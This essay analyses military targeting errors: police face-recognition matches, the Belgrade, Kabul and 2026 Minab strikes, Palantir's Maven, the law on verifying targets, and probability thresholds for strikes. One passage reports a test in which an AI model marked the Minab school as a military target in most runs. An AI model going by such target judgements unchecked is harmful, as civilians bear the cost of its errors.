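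### A face match and then a line-up

Police use of face recognition shows how a human check can repeat a machine's mistake. Police give the software a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, and it searches a database of driving licence or arrest photographs for the most similar faces. If the culprit isn't in the database, the software may still return a look-alike. A detective then puts the look-alike's photograph in a line-up with several others and asks a witness to choose.

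In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Software had linked a still from the shop's security video to an old driving licence photograph of him. A security contractor then picked him from a line-up of six photographs, but she had only watched the video and hadn't seen the theft itself. Her choice therefore repeated the comparison the software had already made between a poor image and Williams's face. The police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

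Three years later, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Face recognition had returned an old arrest photograph of her, and the victim picked it from a line-up. Prosecutors dropped that case too. This time the person who picked the photograph had met the robbers, so the choice could add some evidence, but much less than it seemed to.

Suppose a search leaves a 30% probability that a man is the robber, and witnesses pick the real culprit from a line-up 60% of the time. If police had chosen an innocent man for an unrelated reason, such as owning a similar car, a witness might pick him 5% of the time. If software had chosen him from millions of people because he looks like the robber, a witness might pick him 40% of the time. The same choice then has very different weight:

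- chosen for his car: 60 / 5 = 12, which raises 30% to 84%
- chosen for his face: 60 / 40 = 1.5, which raises 30% to 39%

The figures are invented, but the reason for the difference is real. The search picks out people who look like the culprit, and that same resemblance misleads the witness. Better software won't necessarily solve this, because it may find an even closer look-alike when the culprit isn't in the database.

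The document that gave police the match for Williams carried a warning that it was an investigative lead and not probable cause for an arrest. Police arrested him anyway, perhaps because the line-up seemed to confirm the match. Williams sued, and in a June 2024 settlement Detroit agreed that its police may no longer arrest someone based on a face recognition result alone, or on that result and a line-up that directly follows from it. They need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers and to audit cases since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A 2024 Maryland law similarly requires additional, independently obtained evidence before police can use a match to establish probable cause.

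The Detroit rule would also be useful for the warehouse. If software selects a building because it looks like known ammunition stores, an analyst who then agrees that it looks like one adds very little evidence.

### A human in the loop

Governments and armed forces often cite a "human in the loop", a person who must approve an action before it happens, as a safeguard against AI errors. The West Point experiment offers some support for this. The cadets rarely followed the AI when it was wrong and they could check the answer themselves. People can also add knowledge that a system lacks, such as that a curfew has forced bakers to deliver at night.

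But human judgement can also make decisions worse. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. Giving people the final word therefore helps only if they have better evidence than the machine or use the same evidence better.

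Anna Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, makes a broader objection in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). She argues that the law of armed conflict assumes an ideal decision-maker who is rational and in control of the technology, but real reviewers are likely to overlook an AI system's mistake when it fits their own assumptions. For example, a system might treat a disabled civilian's way of walking as a sign of threat, and the reviewer might find it suspicious too. Greipl thinks time requirements and similar safeguards may help but are unlikely to be enough. Her argument is legal rather than experimental, but she identifies a kind of dependence between reviewer and system that different data would not remove.

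Explanations from the system don't reliably prevent misplaced trust either. A 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the best designs encourage people to question an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

A force that relies on human approval should be able to show how often its reviewers catch errors. The approval rate doesn't show this, because if reviewers approve 98 of every 100 nominations, the system may be excellent or they may not be looking. Staff could measure how often reviewers catch errors by mixing 20 nominations they know to be wrong into a training exercise. A reviewer who misses four has a measured miss rate of 20%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 44%. It also matters which errors each reviewer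 misses, because a second reviewer who misses the same four catches nothing that the first didn't.

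## Three mistaken strikes: Belgrade, Kabul and Minab

Investigators and journalists have reconstructed three American strikes on the wrong target in enough detail to show what the attackers believed and why. In 1999 a bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, in 2021 a drone hit an aid worker's car in Kabul, and in 2026 missiles hit a school in Minab. The Belgrade and Kabul strikes are included because they show people making the same kinds of mistakes without AI.

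### Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had nominated the building as a target, believing it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The official account comes mainly from CIA director George Tenet's testimony to a congressional committee that July.

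The CIA had the right street address for the arms agency but no map that showed the building. An officer estimated its location by assuming that the house numbers on its street ran the same way as those on parallel streets. This method can find the right neighbourhood but is not precise enough for aiming a bomb. It led the officer to the embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters. Staff then added satellite images and coordinates to the file, which accurately described the building the officer had picked but were not evidence of who worked there.

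Staff checked the target against databases that should have shown any embassy there. China had moved its embassy in 1996 and American officials had visited the new one, but the databases still listed the old address. Finding no embassy at the target's coordinates was therefore almost worthless as evidence, because the search would have given the same result whether or not the embassy was there. Part of the review was also circular, because reviewers compared the target's coordinates with a database entry that an analyst had made from the same nomination, so the two were bound to match.

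One intelligence officer doubted the location and called colleagues about it, but nobody stopped the strike. According to The New York Times (2026), military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. Tenet told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

China did not accept that the strike was a mistake. In October 1999 two European newspapers, citing unnamed NATO officers, reported that it had been deliberate. The American and British governments denied this. The official account explains the strike without assuming it was deliberate, though much of that account comes from the agency that made the error.

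### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a Kabul courtyard, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a white Corolla.

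White Corollas are common in Kabul. The strike team singled out Ahmadi's after the car stopped at a building they associated with Islamic State, and they followed it for about eight hours. They thought the containers that men loaded into the car were explosives, but the containers almost certainly held water. They also thought a computer bag looked like the one used in the airport bombing.

These were real observations of one car, but the team interpreted each with the warning and the earlier observations in mind. Invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the car had a 1% chance of carrying a bomb, and the team then saw six things, each only 1.2 times as likely if the driver was a bomber. Together they would multiply the odds by about 3 and raise the probability to 3%. Someone who already suspected the driver, and treated each observation as three times as likely for a bomber,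 would multiply the odds by 729 and reach 88%.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and presented his findings in November 2021. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, combined with confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes) and breakdowns in communication. He found no violation of the law. The drone video showed a child at the courtyard about two minutes before the launch, though he said the child was easy to miss in real time. His full report remained classified.

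The military at first defended the strike by citing a second explosion as proof that the car had carried explosives. It later concluded that a propane tank had probably caught fire. The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, after journalists had traced Ahmadi's movements that day. The New York Times obtained records of a separate Central Command investigation through a lawsuit and published them in January 2023. They show that analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike and had assessed within three hours that at least three children were dead.

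### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. UN investigators later found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. Reported death tolls differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* gives more than 150, including at least 123 children, and ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gives more than 165. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) gives at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, while The New York Times cites an Iranian figure of at least 175.

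The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and almost everything known about the causes comes from anonymous officials. Many outlets have published similar accounts, but these draw on a smaller number of original investigations. The long account in the Los Angeles Times is a Bloomberg investigation based partly on interviews with officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, and several other articles repeat Bloomberg's findings. The New York Times and CNN did their own reporting, but some of their sources may be the same people, or people who saw the same findings.

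The state of the site is much better established, because anyone can buy satellite images of it. The school building had once been inside a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, and was still less than 100 yards from a Guard naval installation. Military Times reports Amnesty International's finding that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, and the New York Times found the same dates in its own analysis of the images. The Times also found that the watchtowers near the building had been removed, three public entrances opened, the walls painted blue and pink, and a sports field marked out. The school had its own website.

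### The note and the database

At least one American analyst noted the changes in 2019, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database used for targeting. The main database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs that database, which is called the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting in the Los Angeles Times, describes it as a system from the 1980s that still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB. In Syria in the mid-2010s,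 some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

The Decoder says the analyst's note identified a school, but the fuller Bloomberg account mentions only remarks about modifications to the site. If the note identified a school, the building should have been taken off the target list, whereas a note about new walls should have led someone to look again. Either way, linking the databases would have helped only if someone had then read the note and acted on it. Analysts reportedly reviewed the building several times without anyone correcting the entry.

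The age of the images may not explain the mistake either. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The walls and entrances seem to have been complete by 2017, and a 2018 image already shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Anyone who wasn't expecting a military compound could probably have seen these clues in the old images, though the clues are much easier to see now that everyone knows the building was a school.

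### One record, many reviewers

The data that the DIA passed to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, still labelled the school building as a military target. Officers there used the data to create the strike coordinates. Staff also entered the uncorrected record into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets, and its output listed the site as a recommended target for the first day.

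Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews normally take part in approving such a target. If they all started from the DIA's label, their approvals were not separate evidence that the label was right. A lawyer can correctly advise that a Revolutionary Guard naval facility is a lawful target, and a launch crew can hit the coordinates exactly, without either knowing that the building is no longer such a facility.

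The reviewers needed evidence that didn't depend on the record, and several checks could have supplied it. When the DIA's data is old, officers are supposed to verify the target with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The New York Times reported in March that investigators did not yet know who had failed to do this or why. An optional procedure called target vetting also tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command requested it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) presents an internet search as the simplest remedy, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

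CNN's sources gave a harsher account, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. They said that senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential Iranian targets for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. Those warnings were general, so commanders could have known about them without knowing about the analyst's note on Minab. But if CNN's sources are right, the problem wasn't only that information had failed to reach commanders.

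### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that this left less time to decide on targets. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to list proposed targets and check how well they fitted the operation's aims. With Maven, they did much of that work in several minutes.

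In an interview quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, presented the speed of target planning as an achievement. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the second Gulf War had taken 50 to 100 people six months, while in the current war one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. At 12 hours a day, that allows about five minutes per target. This is a supplier's claim about its own product, and other people presumably reviewed the targets too. Still, five minutes is enough to confirm that a record is complete but hardly enough to compare satellite images from several years.

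Some staff at Central Command also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about a target. Bloomberg's sources could not explain why the staff expected this. Palantir's spokesperson denied that the company had any duty to vouch for the data or spot flaws in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms.

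If staff relied on the software to flag outdated records, which it did not do, they were worse off than if they had known there was no check. They would have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that a record was current, and might not have looked at the date themselves. Palantir has reportedly added a check of this kind since the strike.

### The team that did not look

After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon had expanded its staff for preventing civilian harm. Their reviews include mapping the civilians around a target, estimating who is present and finding ways to strike at lower risk to them. Because this work starts from where civilians are rather than what the enemy is doing, it is a more independent check than rereading the target file.

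Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of these units. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in total, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory.

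A review might not have saved the school, as the Los Angeles Times account acknowledges. A team that took its map of schools from the same database would have repeated the mistake. One person reviewing more than 1,000 targets might never have reached the one in Minab. A full team using current images and public listings would have had a much better chance of catching the error.

### Was AI at fault?

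At first, officials told The New York Times that the error was probably an ordinary human mistake in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti reported that former military officials also attributed it to people, namely those who gather intelligence and compile target lists. Months later, officials involved in the internal investigation told Bloomberg that some personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

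These statements are more compatible than they first appear. People left the wrong label in the database, probably long before Maven used it. The software then processed the label as it was, and some people trusted the software to have caught such errors. The claim that AI did not invent this target seems well supported. AI could still have contributed, because the speed it allowed left less time for checks, and people's trust in it may have led them to check less.

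Nobody outside the investigation can tell what each AI component did with the Minab record. Military Times reports that Anthropic's Claude ranked targets by importance within Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. It is also unclear whether planners would have chosen the school without Maven. They were looking for the Revolutionary Guard's naval sites anyway, and in Belgrade people struck the wrong building using much slower methods.

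Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would be unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than human-led systems. A later test casts some doubt on this. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report, says that the research institute Vals AI showed current models satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark or rank military targets. One image showed a playground with children. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69% of ordinary runs.

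The result is weak evidence about what happened in February, because Opus 5.5 came out months later and results varied widely between developers. Asking a model to find military targets may also push it to name something, much as the search for a white Corolla did in Kabul. Still, the result suggests that AI's advantage depends on the information it is given. A system that looks up the building's name might well have found the school's website, while one shown only a building beside a naval base could repeat the human mistake.

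### The unpublished report

After a strike, analysts normally assess the damage in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the missile hit its intended target, and CNN's sources said analysts completed them within a week. The third is a fuller review, generally by the DIA, of all the available intelligence about the strike. By early July nobody had ordered it. One source said it could not run at the same time as the independent investigation, but others called its absence unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

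Central Command also restricted access to the investigators' interviews, even though they might have helped commanders who were still attacking Iran. If one record in the database was years out of date, others used for later strikes could have been too.

The investigation began in March under a general from outside Central Command, and the command received findings in April. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over the report. In mid-October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, cited unnamed sources who said Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

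A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would not start while the Pentagon described the investigation as unfinished. No release seems to have been reported by early December 2026. Democrats take control of Congress in January and, as The Times of Israel's *Trump denies reported plan to sack ‘bad ass’ Hegseth as defense secretary* notes, will then be able to open their own investigations.

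Until the report appears, the satellite images remain the strongest evidence that the school was recognisable. The accounts of the 2019 note, the expectations about Maven and the missing civilian-harm review come from officials whom the public can't question. Those officials may be right, but people inside an organisation can have reasons to emphasise a rival office's mistake or a supplier's software.

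### Maven's early use in Somalia

Minab is one strike, so it can't show whether targeting with Maven kills more or fewer civilians overall. In November 2026, Shabibi examined that question using records from Airwars, a British organisation that monitors civilian harm from air strikes. The analysis compares the two years before the US military introduced Maven's image recognition in Somalia, in December 2017, with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures.

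| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The last row is calculated from the first two. There were 3.2 times as many deaths, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be chance. Before Maven arrived, about nine of 64 strikes, or one in seven, harmed civilians, and with so few cases the underlying share could plausibly have been anywhere from 8% to 25%.

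Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the rules for strikes there. Those rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-level commanders approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even without AI.

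Maven could also have contributed, since its purposes included finding more targets and speeding up strikes. Its first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain, though that figure may not apply to Somalia, where developers had obtained the first training footage. To separate Maven's effect from that of the new rules, researchers would need to compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi is right that these data contain no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but they also don't show that it increased harm.

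The death counts are also disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command accepted only two civilian casualties in Somalia from more than a decade of strikes and raids, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. Common Dreams quotes an Airwars minimum of 92 deaths since 2007, but Airwars' figures for the two periods in the table add up to 104. Airwars may have added or revised cases between the two counts. If it had better sources for the later years, some of the rise in recorded deaths could reflect better reporting.

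### From single failures to error rates

The Belgrade embassy strike is enough on its own to show that a database check can confirm a mistake by comparing it with a copy of the same mistake. A force that uses similar checks has reason to fix them even if it doesn't know how often this happens, because the harm is severe when it does.

Known failures are a poor basis for estimating how often strikes go wrong. Journalists investigated Minab because more than a hundred children died at a site visible in public satellite images. If the same database had led to a strike on an empty building that the Revolutionary Guard had abandoned years earlier, probably nobody outside the military would have heard of it. The one known mistake among the first day's 1,000 targets could be the only one, or one of 50.

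Failures alone also cannot show which warning signs matter. Suppose a force finds that all ten of its known mistaken strikes relied on records more than five years old. If 90% of its correct strikes did too, an old record is only 1.1 times as common among the mistakes and is almost useless as a warning. If only 10% did, an old record is ten times as common among the mistakes and is a much more useful warning. To learn the percentage, the force would have to check a random sample of its strikes, including those that everyone believes succeeded.

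## How much certainty a strike requires

The warehouse file supports a 59% probability that the building holds ammunition, and the commander has to decide whether that is enough to bomb it. No treaty sets a percentage, but international law requires attackers to check their targets and sets rules for what to do when they are in doubt. Governments, courts and scholars have tried to work out how much certainty these rules require.

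### The duty to verify and the rule on doubt

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, so a planner with weeks to prepare and an archive of satellite images has to do more than a platoon under fire.

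Under Article 50, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52, if they doubt whether a building normally dedicated to civilian purposes is helping the enemy's military action, they must presume that it isn't. The article gives a school, a house and a place of worship as examples. Lawyers could argue about whether the presumption also covers a warehouse.

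Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. Attackers almost always have some doubt, so if any doubt were enough, hardly any attack would be lawful. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that it understood Article 50 to apply only when "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information.

The presumption also protects civilians only if somebody has doubts, and a planner who reads "naval base" in an official database may have none. The duty to verify is more useful here because it applies even to planners who feel sure.

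More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. They are still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as obligatory. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats the duty to verify as a customary rule that binds the United States. The rule on doubt is more contested. The US Defense Department maintained in its Law of War Manual that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. It reversed this position in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

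This matters most when a file is nearly empty, because a lack of information now counts against a strike. It matters less for the warehouse, because the informant's report does "indicate" a military objective and the manual doesn't specify how strong the indication has to be.

### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

Governments have added their own policy standards. American rules of engagement have commonly required "positive identification", which they define as reasonable certainty that the target is a legitimate military one. In 2013 the Obama administration adopted stricter rules for counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones, requiring near certainty both that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The first Trump administration loosened these rules in Somalia, the Biden administration restored much of their strictness in 2022, and the press reported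 that the second Trump administration relaxed them again in 2025. A president can make such changes without altering the law, which remains the minimum.

No administration has published a percentage for either standard. The 2013 policy required near certainty about two claims. If near certainty means 95% and errors about the two claims are independent, both will be true in only about 90% of strikes. A commander who hears "near certainty" should therefore ask which claim it refers to, because an analyst can be nearly certain that a man is in a house without being nearly certain that he is a militant or that he is alone.

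### The reasonable commander

Courts generally ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted Lothar Rendulic, a German general, on the charge of laying waste to northern Norway. He had done so because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came, and the judges assessed the danger as it had appeared to him. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a similar test to individual targets when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the siege of Sarajevo. The judges held that soldiers may not attack a person when it isn't reasonable in their circumstances to believe that the person is a combatant.

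Under this test, a commander who checks properly and reaches 95% certainty may have acted reasonably even if the strike hits a bakery. Guessing is unreasonable even if the strike happens to hit an ammunition store. American lawyers add that the belief must be in good faith. As Just Security points out, however, a sincere but negligent belief does not make a strike lawful, though it may reduce an individual's blame. The available information must also include what the commander could feasibly have found out, because otherwise commanders could meet the test by choosing not to look.

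### The dispute over a number

Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University, is one of the scholars who accept a probability threshold. In his book *Law and Morality at War* (2017), he argues for a demanding standard because he considers killing a civilian a much graver wrong than failing to kill a fighter. An explicit threshold would also let commanders and reviewers see when they disagree. The US Army captains who interpreted the same source grade as anything from 40% to 80% would presumably differ as much over what "reasonable" means.

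The best reply is that the probability estimate may be of little use. The plausible estimates for the warehouse run from 29% to 94%, a range that includes almost any threshold likely to be proposed. An officer who knows that the file needs 90% can reach it by assuming that the ally has its own source and choosing a generous likelihood ratio for the informant. Both assumptions are possible, so he could do this without being dishonest.

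Dorsey (2025) has a related worry about AI. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, she argues that decision-support systems continue a longer trend of turning legal judgements into numerical limits, and that the numbers can displace the reasoning they were meant to assist. One of her examples is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths that armed forces use in deciding whether a strike may go ahead. They could easily come to treat such a figure as an allowance, although the law requires a fresh judgement about each attack.

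Michael Schmitt, a widely cited scholar of targeting law, and Michael Schauss argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) that the required certainty depends on context. They ask how a reasonable attacker would act in the same circumstances, given the value of the target, the danger of waiting and the means available for finding out more. A single percentage threshold can't sensibly apply to both a soldier with two seconds to react and a planner with two months.

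Someone who favours a threshold can reply that this argument supports having several thresholds rather than none. Anyone who approves one target and rejects another is applying a threshold, and an unstated one is easy to lower when headquarters wants more targets. Requiring less certainty for valuable targets also raises a fairness problem, because civilians who resemble an important commander get less protection than those who resemble someone less important, such as a cook.

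The two camps disagree less about fixed targets than they appear to. When staff have had weeks to study a building, there are few contextual reasons to accept a weak case. A force could use a numerical threshold for such targets, but only to rule them out. A building at 59% would stay off the list, and a person would still need to examine the evidence behind the figure for a building at 93%.

### The threshold formula

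Decision theory offers a way to choose the number. Let p be the probability that the target is lawful, L1 the loss from striking a wrongful target and L2 the loss from sparing a lawful one. Striking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L1, and sparing has an expected loss of p × L2. Striking has the smaller expected loss only if:

p > L1 / (L1 + L2)

If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as sparing a lawful target, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%.

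| How bad a wrongful strike is, compared with sparing a lawful target | Threshold | Wrongful strikes among 1,000 targets exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 500 |
| 4 times as bad | 80% | 200 |
| 9 times as bad | 90% | 100 |
| 19 times as bad | 95% | 50 |
| 99 times as bad | 99% | 10 |

Most targets on a real list should be well above the threshold, so the last column is a worst case. It is still relevant when a force attacks 1,000 targets in a day.

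The formula can also be used to infer how a commander weighs the two possible mistakes. A commander who bombs the warehouse at 59% is acting as if killing the people in a bakery were less than one and a half times as bad as leaving an ammunition store alone, a judgment few commanders would state openly. At a threshold of 90%, with a prior of 10%, the evidence needs a combined likelihood ratio of 81. The informant, the ally and the night deliveries have a combined ratio of only 54, even if the ally has its own source.

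### What the formula leaves out

The formula deals only with whether the target is lawful. An attack on a real ammunition store is still illegal if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage". This is the rule of proportionality. Suppose the strike would also harm families next door, whatever the warehouse holds, and call that loss C. The condition becomes:

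p > (L1 + C) / (L1 + L2)

With L1 at 9, L2 at 1 and C at 0.5, the threshold rises from 90% to 95%. If C reaches 1, the harm next door is as great as the loss from sparing the store, and no probability is high enough to justify a strike. This adjustment is at least in the right direction, but it isn't the legal test. Lawyers have never agreed on a common unit for children's lives and artillery shells, so commanders have to judge what is excessive without one.

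The formula also leaves out rights. If sparing a lawful target would be ten times as bad as a wrongful strike, the threshold falls to 9%, and the formula would justify killing someone who is 91% likely to be a civilian. Article 50 is meant to forbid this. People have a right not to be attacked because of a small chance that they are dangerous, and that right holds however large L2 is. The formula can therefore justify requiring more certainty than the law does, but not less.

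Finally, someone has to choose L1 and L2. In practice the attacking side does, and it will suffer the consequences of sparing an enemy store but not those of bombing a bakery.

### When to wait

A commander can often wait for another observation. Suppose further reports have raised the probability that the warehouse is an ammunition store to 92%, and a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as sparing a lawful target. The probability is above the 90% threshold, so striking now is better than never striking. But a drone could look through the loading doors tomorrow. It would detect ammunition crates in 80% of real stores and mistakenly report them in 4% of ordinary warehouses. Its errors are independent of the earlier reports.

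Of 1,000 buildings in the same position, 920 would hold ammunition and 80 would not. If commanders strike them all immediately, they hit 80 ordinary warehouses, for a loss of 80 × 9 = 720. If they wait and strike only where the drone sees crates, they hit about three ordinary warehouses and spare 184 real stores, for a loss of about 29 + 184 = 213. Where the drone sees no crates, the probability of ammunition falls to 71%, so sparing those buildings is right.

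The armed group may move the ammunition while staff wait for the drone. In this example, the drone is worth the delay unless the group would empty more than about two-thirds of the stores before a strike was possible, assuming that staff would notice they were empty. That fraction is surprisingly high, given that the file had already passed the threshold.

The look is valuable because its result could change the decision. A second informant with the same error rates as the first could raise the warehouse's probability from 59% to just under 90% at most, so neither answer from him would permit a strike on its own. A repeat of the ally's report would not justify any delay.

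Sometimes delay endangers people. Suppose the group will fire the shells at a crowded town tonight, so that sparing a real weapons store is as bad as bombing a bakery. The threshold for a strike then falls to 50%. Even if the drone saw no crates, the probability that the building is a weapons store would be 71%, and the commander would still strike. Sending the drone therefore could not change the decision, and people could die during the hours it took.

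A claim that waiting is dangerous also needs evidence, because the danger exists only if the warehouse holds shells. The formula already includes this danger in L2, so a commander who also lets it raise his estimate of p counts it twice. The strike team in Kabul was at risk of making this mistake, because a single warning made the white Corolla look suspicious and waiting look deadly. If the driver was an aid worker, following him for another hour posed no danger.

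### Relying on a database or an AI system

Nobody in a large headquarters can check everything personally, so a pilot relies on the coordinates and a lawyer relies on the description of the target. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslav tribunal accepted this kind of reliance when it reviewed the Belgrade embassy bombing. It concluded in 2000 that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought that senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had supplied the wrong information. The committee described the duty to do everything feasible as "high but not absolute", and added that a few failures do not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases.

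This is a fair defence of individuals, but the organisation may still have behaved unreasonably. Each person can sensibly assume that someone else has checked, so a target can go unchecked. The argument from a very high percentage also depends on a measured error rate, which armed forces rarely have for their databases.

Just Security's analysis is stricter. Under US doctrine, targeting officers must use current data and review all the relevant intelligence instead of accepting a label from a database. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the label for Minab, shares responsibility for confirming that a target is lawful with Central Command's targeting officers and lawyers and the approving commander. A legal review based on the old label would not have revealed the mistake, which the article takes as a sign that the system failed rather than an individual.

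The age of a record is a practical test of whether relying on it was reasonable. Suppose an entry was 95% likely to be right when it was recorded, and 2% of such sites change their use each year. After ten years it is 78% likely to be right, so its age alone puts it below the 90% threshold. The 2% is invented, but a planner who doesn't know the real rate has even less reason to rely on the entry unchecked. At Minab the site was fixed and anyone could buy recent images of it, so checking was cheap. Commanders may have valued surprise on the first day of the war, but they could have looked at the images before it began.

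An AI output deserves the same treatment. Relying on a detector can be reasonable if testers have measured it in similar conditions and on the same question. Relying on the warehouse's 0.87 is much harder to defend, because nobody has checked what the score means and it reuses the other reports. Just Security argues that if Maven took in the old label for Minab without a step to verify it, the software may have "laundered" an existing error, giving it an undeserved look of analytical confidence. A commander who mistakes an old database entry for a fresh judgement may not think to ask how old it is.

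### The UN finding on Minab

In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a group of independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council, assessed the Minab strike against the duty to verify. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that the mission interviewed 73 people inside and outside Iran and studied satellite images, photographs and videos. The United States did not answer the mission's questions.

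The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It reasoned that the failure to update the target database and confirm that the building was a military objective "went beyond mere negligence", because the attackers were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly towards it. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* adds that the experts considered the school the intended point of impact and ruled out a stray missile or collateral damage from the attack on the base next door.

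The finding is not binding and the mission is not a court, although prosecutors could use its work. The White House and the State Department rejected the finding. The Pentagon declined to comment and said its own investigation was continuing.

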